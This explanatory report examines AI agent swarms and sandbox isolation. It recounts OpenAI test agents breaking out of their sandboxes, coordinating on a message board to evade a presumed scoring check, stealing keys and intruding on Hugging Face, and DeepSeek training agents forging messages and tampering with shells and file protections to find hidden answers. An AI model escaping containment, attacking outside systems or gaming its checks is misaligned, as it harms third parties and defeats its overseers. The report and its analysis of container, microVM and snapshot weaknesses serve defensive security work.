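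But the same board spread a mistake. After reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the calculated flags would probably have earned a pass. Agents warned newcomers about the check, and hundreds of agents worked on getting around it, which took up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. Communication had made the group's errors more correlated.

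### Where the speed runs out

Every agent needs the model, which runs on servers with limited capacity. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and the servers can produce 20,000 a second in total. Then 400 agents can write at full speed at once. If 1,000 try, each gets 20 tokens a second and takes two and a half times as long to write a command. In practice the servers can support more than 400 agents, because many will be waiting for a tool at any time.

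Tools cause delays that a faster model can't remove. An eight-minute test suite holds up the agent for eight minutes, or longer on a crowded machine like the one that slowed DeepSeek's chess agent. Outside services can also be slower than the model. The agents controlled some of Hugging Face's machines through a script that checked for new commands only every five seconds.

Rate limits affect ordinary swarms in particular, because the group can exceed what a service allows even when each agent behaves reasonably. The training service in *Sandman* hit such a limit when it tried to stop its old sandboxes. OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the Artifactory server they all depended on that it failed late on 4 July, four days before the agents set up the message board they used in the attack.

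If several agents divide one job between them, the parts that have to happen in order set another limit. Let *s* be the fraction of the work that must be done in sequence. With *n* agents sharing the rest perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Under Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, the sequential part of a job limits how much adding agents can speed it up. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 agents finish about nine times as fast as one, and the speedup can never exceed ten times, however many agents are added. Repeated attempts at the same task avoid most of this limit because no attempt has to wait for another, but the limit still applies to a project in which one agent plans the work and assembles what the others produce.

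Coordination adds to the sequential part. At one second each, an agent on the July board would have needed more than 19 hours to read all 70,000 messages and files. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of its name) took on organising the others and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Wijk and colleagues estimate that while it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP. The swarm therefore organised itself to some extent, but this took time that a lone agent could have spent on its task.

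### What the Hugging Face log can tell us about speed

The most detailed public record of a swarm's pace comes from its victim. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of the attack, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the same log, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to that number, and both pages put the peak on the third day. Dividing the time by the number of actions gives the average gap:

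| Date | Recovered actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

Over the whole period, the average was one action every 22 seconds. A practised person at a keyboard could match that pace for an hour, and a small team working in shifts could perhaps match it for four and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed and led nowhere. It would be much harder to get people to continue through so many failures. If nine out of ten actions had failed, the agents would still have taken a useful step roughly every four minutes, day and night.

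The agents also kept trying after failures. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, yet the agents got into one secret object that held 136 keys. In his blog post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) relays the company's own lesson that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, but agents can test more paths and replace failed ones sooner. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not.

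The 22-second average is a poor measure of how fast any one agent worked, and it almost certainly understates the pace of the whole swarm. Hugging Face built the log mainly from files it recovered from the agents' base on Modal, and matched them against its own records. Most of what the agents did inside OpenAI's sandboxes would have left no trace there. The log may also omit actions that reached Hugging Face by another route.

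The log may be missing many commands, as a rough calculation shows. About 700 agents were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. If each had issued one command a minute for a single hour, they would have produced 42,000 commands, more than twice as many as the log contains for the entire campaign. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation, has since filled some gaps. It used public traces to find previously unreported behaviour, including attempts to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

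A single "action" might also be anything from a trivial check to starting a script that runs many commands. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that the responders' 17,000 events were mixed with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like malware. The log is probably more reliable as a record of when activity rose and fell than as a total count. Wijk and colleagues used a different source, OpenAI's copy of the message board, and also found that activity peaked on 11 July.

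### How much faster than people?

Once the agents could run code on one Hugging Face worker, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative and host-level access across several clusters, according to OpenAI. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* examines files that the agents left in two public repositories over eight hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July. During that time, the agents gained full control of a host by three independent routes and ran four systems for controlling machines remotely. According to the article, a human team would normally spread this work over weeks or months.

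That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The article includes no measurements of a human team attacking the same systems, and it notes that human intruders often lie dormant between stages on purpose. The agents also made little effort to avoid wasted work. Their three routes to the same result may reflect several agents working on one problem in parallel, which saves time only if some routes might have failed.

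A smaller intrusion in May 2026 took less than an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* recounts how the security company Sysdig observed an attacker break into a public Marimo notebook, a web page for writing and running Python code. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them from 11 network addresses to get another key, and eventually reached the contents of a database. Sysdig says an AI agent led everything after the break-in.

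The reported hour leaves out any preparation the attacker did beforehand, and an ordinary script can also move quickly along a path that its author already knows. An outside observer has to judge from the commands whether an agent was choosing them as it went. If Sysdig is right, the case shows how quickly an agent can move along a short path when its steps are short and need no approval. It doesn't show the advantage of using hundreds of agents, for which the Hugging Face attack is much better evidence.

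### The same speed in ordinary work and defence

The same arithmetic applies to any task the agents are given. If a model repairs a difficult bug once in 20 attempts, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one repair that passes the tests, and running them in parallel can keep the programmer's wait to a few minutes. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that an agent can be useful without surpassing people at a task, as long as it is better in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

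Investigators benefited from this in July. Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents over the attack log and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study and only a few days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they warn that the agents were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free along with unusually high rate limits. Without the free access or the high limits, the work would have taken longer or covered fewer transcripts.

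Defenders have a harder version of the search problem. If an organisation has 1,000 exposed services and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does is 63%, by the same formula as before. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report on AI and cybersecurity, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI tools across everything they own, while attackers can concentrate on a small part of it.

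However, defenders can search for weaknesses first. They have the source code, can test copies of their systems in disposable sandboxes, and don't have to hide. OpenAI now recommends that organisations have their own agents continuously try to break into their systems, because a configuration that was safe last week may be unsafe after several unrelated changes.

Finding flaws works well in parallel, but somebody still has to repair each one, check that the repair breaks nothing else and install it everywhere, and much of that happens in sequence. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the Artifactory weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its tests on 7 July, and by 9 July the agents had found another way through.

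## How strong is the barrier around one sandbox?

A program opens files and sends data over the network by making requests to a kernel, known as system calls. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in the code that handles any of them might let a program take over the kernel. Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's requests and what an attacker would have to break to get from there to the host.

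### Four designs

A container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel. The kernel shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections, and caps the memory and processor time it can use. A separate program called the container runtime, usually runc, sets up these restrictions when the container starts. The barrier holds only if the kernel and the runtime are free of exploitable faults and the operator hasn't loosened the restrictions. Nearly all Linux software runs unchanged in a container, but coding agents often need to build and start containers of their own, which requires extra privileges. *Why MicroVMs* (2026), from Docker, the company behind the best-known container tools, argues that those privileges undermine the isolation.

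gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls itself. An attacker would normally have to take over Sentry and then find another fault in the parts of the host's kernel that Sentry uses. Sentry still needs the host for some requests, which is why *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a container inside a small virtual machine.

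Sentry has to imitate Linux, and the differences affect some programs. *Sandlock* (2026) warns of compatibility problems and slower performance for build tools that depend on the finer details of system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a gVisor deployment for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time needed to read files in sequence. Those agents wait between half a second and three seconds for each reply from the model, so the delay hardly affects them. It would probably matter more for an agent that compiles a large program.

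A microVM runs a whole guest operating system in a restricted mode built into modern processors. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM controls this mode. A program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the disk, network card and other devices that the guest expects. The agent's system calls go to the guest's own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and must find a fault in KVM or the monitor to escape.

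AWS developed Firecracker for short-lived cloud jobs and has used it in its Lambda and Fargate services since 2018. Firecracker keeps the monitor small by imitating only a few devices. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) describes two further layers of protection. Firecracker runs inside a confining process called the jailer, and a filter limits the system calls that Firecracker itself can make. An attacker who takes over the monitor would still have to get past these restrictions.

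Most Linux software, including Docker, works in a microVM, but the short list of devices rules out some features. DeepSeek's version of Firecracker cannot share a host directory with the guest, so the company had to build a separate storage path for microVMs. Firecracker also runs only on Linux hosts, so Docker wrote its own monitor for Mac and Windows laptops. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what an agent can do inside them. Docker's product and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Some of the failures reflect a product's purpose. For example, Shuru, one of the three that passed 12, is meant to isolate single tool runs for an agent that stays on the host.

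A full virtual machine relies on the same processor feature, but its monitor imitates many more devices. QEMU, the monitor that DeepSeek uses for Android, can imitate graphics cards, USB ports and sound cards. The extra devices allow a full virtual machine to run almost any operating system, but each one adds code in which an attacker might find a fault.

The table gives rough figures for overhead. *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a web guide, supplies the figures for the first three designs, and Stealth Cloud supplies those for QEMU. Neither source ran all four designs on the same machine, so only the large differences are meaningful.

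| Design | Kernel that answers the agent | Barrier to the host | Start-up time | Memory overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Host kernel and runtime | 10–50 ms | about 10 MB |
| gVisor | Sentry | Sentry, then the host kernel | about 100 ms | about 20 MB |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest's own | KVM and Firecracker | about 125 ms | about 5 MB |
| Full virtual machine | The guest's own | KVM and QEMU | 1–10 seconds | 128–512 MB |

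Firecracker's 5 MB figure leaves out most of the memory a microVM needs. According to Unikraft, a company that sells microVM technology, "micro" describes the monitor, not the size of what runs in the VM. The guest's kernel and its copies of file data need memory too. DeepSeek's highest reported densities, 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, are a better guide to the difference in practice.

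### What reaches the host

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on one Linux server with their default settings. They ran the same short data-analysis script 100 times in each product and recorded which kinds of system call the monitor or runtime made on the host. They also chose 14 kernel features that had played a part in past attacks and checked how many of them code in the sandbox could reach.

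| Product | Design | Kinds of system call on the host | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 62 | 11 |

The system-call counts closely match the designs. In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles most requests, so few reach the host. Filters add to the difference. Firecracker's would allow at most 55 kinds of system call and gVisor's at most 84, whatever the agent runs, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such filter on Daytona's container process. Daytona's sandbox also reported the same kernel version as the host, because it has no kernel of its own.

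The last column is harder to interpret because reaching a feature means something different in a container than in a microVM. Two of the three microVM products do no better than the container by that count, but a dangerous request in Daytona reaches the host's kernel, while one in a microVM usually reaches the guest's kernel. An attacker who exploits a fault in the guest's kernel gains control of a virtual machine that the platform already planned to delete. Arrakis has the highest count partly because programs in its guests can use KVM, which would let an agent start virtual machines inside its own (nested virtualization).

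Developers look for faults by fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. gVisor's developers do this continuously and in public. None of the three microVM engines had an equivalent when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked. libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no fuzzing programme and no academic study, so its clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

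### Thousands of containers, one kernel

The kernel failures that DeepSeek describes came from mistakes. The text search mentioned earlier caused one. Another happened when an agent practising attacks on a separate target machine accidentally ran the commands in its own container and crashed the kernel underneath it. Huang and colleagues also describe an agent that tried to get around new file protections while looking for hidden answers. It corrupted the file system's internal records, which made the file system shut down.

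A kernel crash stops more runs when more containers share the kernel. Suppose one run in a million crashes its kernel. DSec runs 3 million sandboxes a day, so it would have three crashes a day. If every sandbox had its own kernel, those crashes would stop three runs. If 3,200 containers shared each kernel, they would stop 9,600. A training system might then score some of those runs as failures by the agent, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

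An attacker who takes over a kernel that serves 3,200 containers can likewise read the files and memory of all of them. MicroVMs reduce this risk but don't remove it, because up to 800 of them still share one host kernel and its copy of KVM.

DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside QEMU virtual machines. An agent that breaks out of its container is still inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the physical machine. A kernel crash in one virtual machine stops only the containers in that virtual machine.

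But these virtual machines can be large enough to hold a great many containers. The ones in DeepSeek's container tests had 192 processor threads and 512 GB of memory. The extra barrier therefore protects the physical machine much better than it protects the containers from one another. DeepSeek also keeps different users' sandboxes apart, which limits how far a kernel fault can spread but leaves some capacity unused. Huang and colleagues write that their file and network controls are not a general defence against agents that trigger kernel bugs.

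### When the barrier itself has a fault

In November 2025, runc's developers disclosed three security flaws in the container runtime. A flaw in runc is serious even if the kernel has none, because runc uses privileges to set up each container that the container itself should never have.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked at how long such fixes take to reach a sandbox. When developers coordinate the disclosure of a flaw, the fix is usually ready the same day, and the delay after that depends on the product. Daytona's standard installation included the repaired runc. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu's software archive would have missed the fixes, because Ubuntu had judged them too intrusive to add to its older version.

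MicroVM products also fall behind on updates. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same release of Firecracker for 399 days, and Arrakis hadn't changed its release of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025. An old release isn't necessarily vulnerable, but its users may miss a fix when one appears. For an operator choosing between two microVM products, the update policy may matter more than the choice of monitor.

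Researchers also made a serious flaw in KVM public on 6 July 2026, together with a demonstration in which a guest crashes its host, according to Ubuntu's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026). The flaw affects nested virtualization on Intel and AMD processors. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reports that the faulty code had been in Linux for 16 years and that no real attacks were known when the announcement was published. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that the flaw could give a guest full control of the host.

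Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU can all use KVM, so a small monitor doesn't protect against a fault in KVM itself. The operator has to fix such a fault by updating the host's kernel, since nothing installed in the guest would help. Operators who don't let guests start their own virtual machines should be much less exposed, which is a good reason to turn that feature off for agents that don't need it.

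According to The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, the researcher behind Januscape had published two other Linux kernel disclosures in the preceding ten weeks. One of them was the first public demonstration of a guest escaping through KVM on Arm processors.

Firecracker has had flaws too. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* cites one from 2026, CVE-2026-5747, and argues that AWS can fix individual flaws but can't remove the imitated devices, where people and AI models will keep finding more. Edera has an interest in this argument because it sells a competing design without those devices. The general point is still sound, because every device a guest can use depends on code that could contain mistakes. But a design without the devices still depends on the hypervisor, the software that controls the virtual machines, which can also have flaws.

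AI models can now find some of these faults themselves. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times and failed to escape Firecracker, though it crashed the host. The test started the agent on the host and gave it access to the guest from there.

### Leaks through the processor

Two sandboxes can leak data to each other even if the kernel, the runtime and the monitor all work as designed. Programs on the same processor share some of its internal memory. One program can sometimes work out what another has been doing by timing its own operations, and recover pieces of its data, such as a password. The leak doesn't directly give the attacker control of the host, but the attacker might be able to gain control with a stolen password.

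In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tried known attacks of this kind against Firecracker. They found that it added little protection of its own, and in two cases the defences AWS recommended didn't stop the attack. Processors and their software have changed since then, so the result is a poor guide to whether those attacks would work today. But it does show that a separate kernel doesn't solve the problem, because the leak occurs in hardware that both guests share.

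AWS counts these attacks among the threats it plans for. The published version of *Microarchitectural Security of Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, by Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, identifies a conflict of interest here, because the attacks depend on shared hardware and serverless services need shared hardware to grow cheaply. The same conflict is acute for a swarm platform, which can run hundreds of sandboxes on a machine only because they take turns on the same processor cores.

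The most reliable remedy is to give each customer separate cores or machines, but then one customer's idle capacity can't be used by another. DSec controls which sandboxes run side by side on a core, but it groups them by priority to improve speed, so two urgent sandboxes with different owners could presumably still share a core. This matters less for DeepSeek, whose users all work for one company, than for a cloud provider whose customers are strangers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left processor leaks and attacks between customers out of their study, so a cloud customer can learn little about either risk from a product's results there.

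### A microVM for every agent?

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that Firecracker offers the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for this. Docker also gives each agent session its own microVM and claims that users no longer have to trade speed or compatibility for safety, but its product failed four of SideKernel's 23 tests.

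If every task runs in a microVM, the operator also doesn't have to predict which ones are dangerous. The text search that crashed a kernel was an ordinary command, and nobody reading the task description would have expected trouble.

The main argument against switching completely to microVMs is cost. At DeepSeek's highest reported densities, the 380,000 sandboxes of its peak would fit on about 119 machines as containers but would need 475 as microVMs, about three times as many machines as one unit has. Those densities may not be the limits, and better memory sharing might narrow the gap, but a platform that switched completely would probably have to buy many more machines or run fewer agents.

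MicroVMs are also a poor fit for very short jobs. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to start, startup takes up more than two-thirds of the total time. *Sandlock* instead restricts an ordinary process with features already in the Linux kernel, and its target startup time is under 10 milliseconds. The agent's code then runs on the host's kernel, as it would in a container.

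Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different barrier for each product. Code from the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, where it has no access to the user's own files. On a developer's computer, Claude Code uses restrictions built into the operating system, and the developer can judge any command that needs an exception. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a full virtual machine because most of its users can't be expected to judge them.

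The virtual machine caused problems of its own. In Cowork's first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the harness out but kept running commands inside. Customers' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which makes it harder for a company to notice an agent doing something wrong.

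According to Anthropic, its hypervisors, its system-call filters and gVisor have all been dependable. However, a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself let files out through a permitted service. A stronger barrier around the sandbox wouldn't have prevented that, and the engineering time might have been better spent on the proxy.

Matching the barrier to the risk is reasonable, then, as long as the operator can estimate the risk. *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, from the vendor Edera, also treats isolation as a matter of degree. The risk depends on the model as well as the task. The same bug repair is riskier with an agent that can find new faults in a kernel, because it might use them when the repair gets difficult. A container may be enough for a weak model on a private machine with nothing valuable nearby, but it is a poor choice for a test that asks a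 strong model to break into systems.

OpenAI's July tests ran in containers, and on 9 July two agents independently gained full administrative rights in the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It is also adding two independent layers of network control, because the agents had reached the internet through the package mirror. The virtual machine requirement doesn't specify whether each agent gets its own. If several agents share one, an agent that takes it over can still reach the others' work.

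## What does deleting a sandbox remove, and what remains?

An agent that never escapes its sandbox can still install malware there along with a package, damage the compiler or write a customer's data to a temporary file. Deleting the sandbox removes all of this, and the next task starts from the stored image.

Security engineers call this non-persistence. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, includes a control for starting components in a known state and ending them after each session or at regular intervals. NIST says one benefit is that the operator doesn't first have to find out whether an intruder got in, which is often difficult. Malware in the Sphinx sandbox would be gone in about 15 minutes even if nobody noticed it, whereas on an ordinary server it stays until somebody does.

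NIST also assumes that some attacks will succeed given enough time. Replacing a component regularly gives each attack less time and forces the intruder to break in again. But these benefits depend on deleting the sandbox completely, starting from a clean image, and replacing the sandbox before an attack can finish.

### Is a quarter of an hour short enough?

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough test of the last condition. Its median container lasts 17.4 minutes, enough for about 70 commands if an agent issues one every 15 seconds. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters, so an attack of that kind would rarely finish within the lifetime of a typical sandbox.

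Stealing a password is much quicker and may take only two commands, one to read the file and another to send it out. In the Marimo case, deleting the first machine after 17 minutes might have been too late, because the attacker used the stolen credentials from other addresses.

The 1% of DeepSeek's sandboxes that last more than three hours also matter more than their share suggests. At 3 million sandboxes a day, they number 30,000, and because they run longer, they make up more than 1% of the sandboxes running at any moment. If 99 of every 100 sandboxes last 17.4 minutes and the other lasts three hours, the 100 together run for about 1,903 minutes, and the long one accounts for 180 of those. An intruder who breaks into a running sandbox at random would then have about a one-in-eleven chance of landing in a long-lived one, with an average of an hour and a half left to run.

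Commercial sandboxes can last even longer. AWS preserves the state of a Lambda MicroVM for up to eight hours, about 28 times DeepSeek's median. Pausing a sandbox also gives an intruder more time, since malware in its memory resumes along with the agent. An operator could set a shorter limit, but that would cut off long tasks that were going well. Saving the disk and continuing in a new sandbox would preserve both the work and the intruder's files.

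### What the platform keeps

Deletion is rarely complete, because a platform needs to keep some things for later tasks.

| What remains | Why the platform keeps it | What it could carry into a later task |
|---|---|---|
| Images | New sandboxes start from them | A tampered package or a forgotten answer |
| Snapshots | To resume or copy a prepared sandbox | Altered files, and running malware if the snapshot includes memory |
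| Caches | To avoid fetching the same data twice | A corrupted copy of shared files |
| Logs | To return results and investigate faults | Answers, passwords or customer data |
| Reused environments | To skip the setup | Files or processes that the cleanup missed |
| Saved agent memory | To continue a conversation | An instruction planted by an outsider |

An agent can't normally change a shared image or cache on DSec, because everything it writes goes into its own sandbox's layer. To change one, it would first have to take over the host or the storage system. Saved memory is easier to contaminate, because the agent only has to read malicious text. If a web page planted an instruction in a Claude Code conversation, the agent would read it again when the customer reopened the session on a new virtual machine.

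NIST recommends that organisations dispose of originals, copies and archived records, including logs that may contain personal information. A platform that promises to delete a customer's data therefore has to delete what is stored outside the sandbox too. It also has to decide how long to keep logs that an investigator might need.

DSec's reusable containers for short jobs carry a more direct risk, because its best-effort cleanup may leave something behind. If the cleanup missed a background process, the next job would share its container with that process. A public cloud service that reused containers between customers would take a larger risk than DeepSeek does.

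*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker et al., 2021) reports that AWS Lambda also reuses warm microVMs. Google's warm pool has a similar name but avoids the problem, because nobody has used the waiting sandboxes yet.

### Agents that search for leftovers

Leftover data can matter even when nobody planted it. Agents on DSec searched for answers in logs from chronus, the program that runs their shell sessions. According to Huang and colleagues, some agents also sent chronus forged messages that looked like user requests. Others tried to replace the shell program that chronus starts, either to avoid checks or to insert commands into later sessions.

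An agent may build an environment in a sandbox that other agents later start from. If the building agent had the task's reference answer, a copy might remain in a temporary file in that environment. DeepSeek therefore gives building agents and training agents separate accounts and removes leftover data from the writable layer before saving the image.

Cleaning a used sandbox is error-prone because it requires anticipating every place where an answer might be. Copying a short list of approved files into a new image would be safer, but it could leave out something the task needs.

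While agents are running, DeepSeek restricts them with AppArmor, a Linux feature that controls which files a program can read or change. AppArmor also controls access to sockets, the channels through which programs such as chronus receive messages. These restrictions apply even to an agent with root rights, which is essential on DSec because the sample Sphinx request gives the agent root from the start. The agent that corrupted its file system was trying to get around these restrictions.

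Deleting the sandbox does little about this kind of cheating, because by then the score has already left it and the training algorithm may have made the behaviour more likely. Huang and colleagues warn that checks on the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. An operator who discovered the cheating later would have to discard the affected runs and perhaps return to an earlier copy of the model.

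### One bad snapshot, a thousand sandboxes

Cleaning a sandbox before saving a snapshot also matters for malware, because the snapshot can spread malicious code that deletion would have removed. For example, an agent preparing an environment might install a tampered package that adds code to search for passwords whenever Python starts. The project's tests still pass, so the agent saves a disk snapshot. The platform deletes the original sandbox about 17 minutes after it started, but the malicious code remains in the snapshot.

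A training job then starts 1,000 sandboxes from the snapshot, and all of them contain the extra code. If each lasts 17.4 minutes, the code is present for a total of 290 hours across the sandboxes. The platform deletes every sandbox on time, but the next job that uses the snapshot brings the code back. If agents save further snapshots from these sandboxes, the new snapshots also contain the code.

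An agent that notices malicious code from a shared snapshot can't remove it for the other agents. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on storing microVM snapshots, explains that a snapshot shared by several microVMs has to stay unchanged so that they all start in the same state. Deleting the code in one sandbox therefore leaves it in the snapshot.

Few of DeepSeek's microVM snapshots would spread a fault this widely within one job, because the median microVM image serves a single sandbox. But DeepSeek used 4,889 microVM snapshots in one week. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of containing such a fault, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. On AWS, one bad build could affect every Lambda MicroVM started from its snapshot.

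Snapshots that include memory can preserve more than files. AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that the service saves all running processes, including background programs and scheduled jobs, along with the disk and open network connections. Malware that exists only in memory would disappear if the machine restarted from disk, but a memory snapshot keeps it running.

An addition to NIST's catalogue, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SI-14(1) Non-persistence*, addresses this problem. Whenever an organisation refreshes a component, it should get the software and data from sources it trusts. This is easier if the snapshot has build instructions, which an AWS customer, for example, can correct and run again. An agent that prepares an environment interactively may leave no such instructions, and the operator may have to repeat the work.

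DeepSeek checks the quality of environments that agents build, but the specific rules that Huang and colleagues describe are meant to limit the load on shared machines. Huang and colleagues don't mention a malware scan. An operator would also benefit from a record of which snapshots came from which sandboxes. Without one, removing a bad snapshot could leave later snapshots derived from it in use.

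### When clones make the same random choices

Copying a running machine can create a security risk even if the machine itself is clean. A computer produces most of its random numbers from a stored internal state, which it updates after each number. If two sandboxes start with the same state and receive no fresh randomness, they produce the same numbers. *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks* (Corbet, 2022) warns that an attacker who can predict a machine's random numbers may be able to eavesdrop on its network traffic or compromise its encryption keys.

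Programs also use random numbers to create unique identifiers. A common type contains 122 random bits. If 1,000 sandboxes each generate one independently, the chance that any two match is about one in 10³¹. But sandboxes cloned with identical random state may all generate the same identifier. A database that uses it to tell them apart could then overwrite one sandbox's records with another's.

Encryption can fail in a worse way. Many methods turn a key and a nonce, a number that should be used only once with that key, into a stream of random-looking bits, *s*. The program combines this stream with a message *m* by an operation written ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. If two clones use the same key and nonce, they send *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *m*₂ ⊕ *s*. An eavesdropper can combine the two:

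(*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The secret stream cancels out. Anyone who knows or guesses one message can then work out the other without the key.

A memory snapshot can also preserve a key that a program needed for only a few seconds. If the platform takes the snapshot during that time, the key is saved in a file and may remain there for as long as the snapshot does.

Brooker and colleagues compare several remedies. MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND lets a program mark the memory that holds its secrets or random state, and the system wipes that memory when it suspends the machine. Each clone then has to generate new values. VMGenID lets a machine detect that it is a copy. It is a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever a virtual machine is cloned or restored to an earlier state, according to the current specification, UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*. The guest's kernel can respond to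 a change by reseeding its random-number generator with fresh randomness. SysGenID was a proposal to pass a similar signal to ordinary programs.

None of these is a complete solution, because a program may generate a value before the snapshot and use it later. If it generates a key just before the platform takes the snapshot, every clone may use that key. Reseeding changes only the numbers that the clones generate afterwards.

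Linux now uses VMGenID to reseed the kernel's random number generator. *#snapsafety*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk from AWS, warned that other parts of the kernel and ordinary programs still lacked proper ways to adjust after cloning. Its slides also call VMGenID "slightly racy", because a clone might use its old random state before the guest handles the notification to reseed.

Linux has since added an interface with a counter that makes programs' own random number generators reseed when the kernel's does, according to a 2024 bug report from NetBSD, another operating system. Programs that don't use it have to handle reseeding themselves. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning*, guidance for users of an encryption library, states that any application with its own generator must reseed it after cloning.

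Some values stay the same even after reseeding. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* gives the example of an identifier that Linux creates at boot, which every clone shares unless the operator replaces it. It also recommends deleting saved random seeds from the disk before taking a snapshot. Firecracker's earlier documentation advised against using snapshots in production without a way to keep guests' secrets and random values unique.

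Today's platforms leave part of this work to the customer. AWS advertises Lambda MicroVMs as having no shared state between jobs, but MicroVMs created from the same image version start with the same state. AWS tells customers to generate identifiers and secrets after a MicroVM starts, and customers can supply code that runs at that point to replace any values left over from the build. AWS also recommends encryption libraries that get their randomness from the operating system, and it supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An image built with an ordinary copy of OpenSSL could lack that protection.

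DeepSeek probably faces a milder version of the problem. Its agents copy environments through disk snapshots, so each copy starts its programs from scratch. When DSec pauses a microVM, it shuts down the original, so two copies don't run at the same time. But a key saved on disk could still reach every copy, and Huang and colleagues don't describe replacing such keys.

Systems that copy a running sandbox many times, such as DeltaBox, are more exposed to the risk of copies generating identical random numbers. Identical numbers can help a researcher compare two attempts under the same conditions, but they are dangerous if the copies use them for encryption or to identify themselves to an outside service.

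### Effects outside the sandbox

Deleting a sandbox can't recall an email or retrieve data that an agent has copied to an outside server. If the agent has pushed a harmful change to a code repository, somebody has to find and reverse it, and other people may have built on it by then. A stolen password also keeps working until its owner changes it, even after the sandbox it leaked from is gone.

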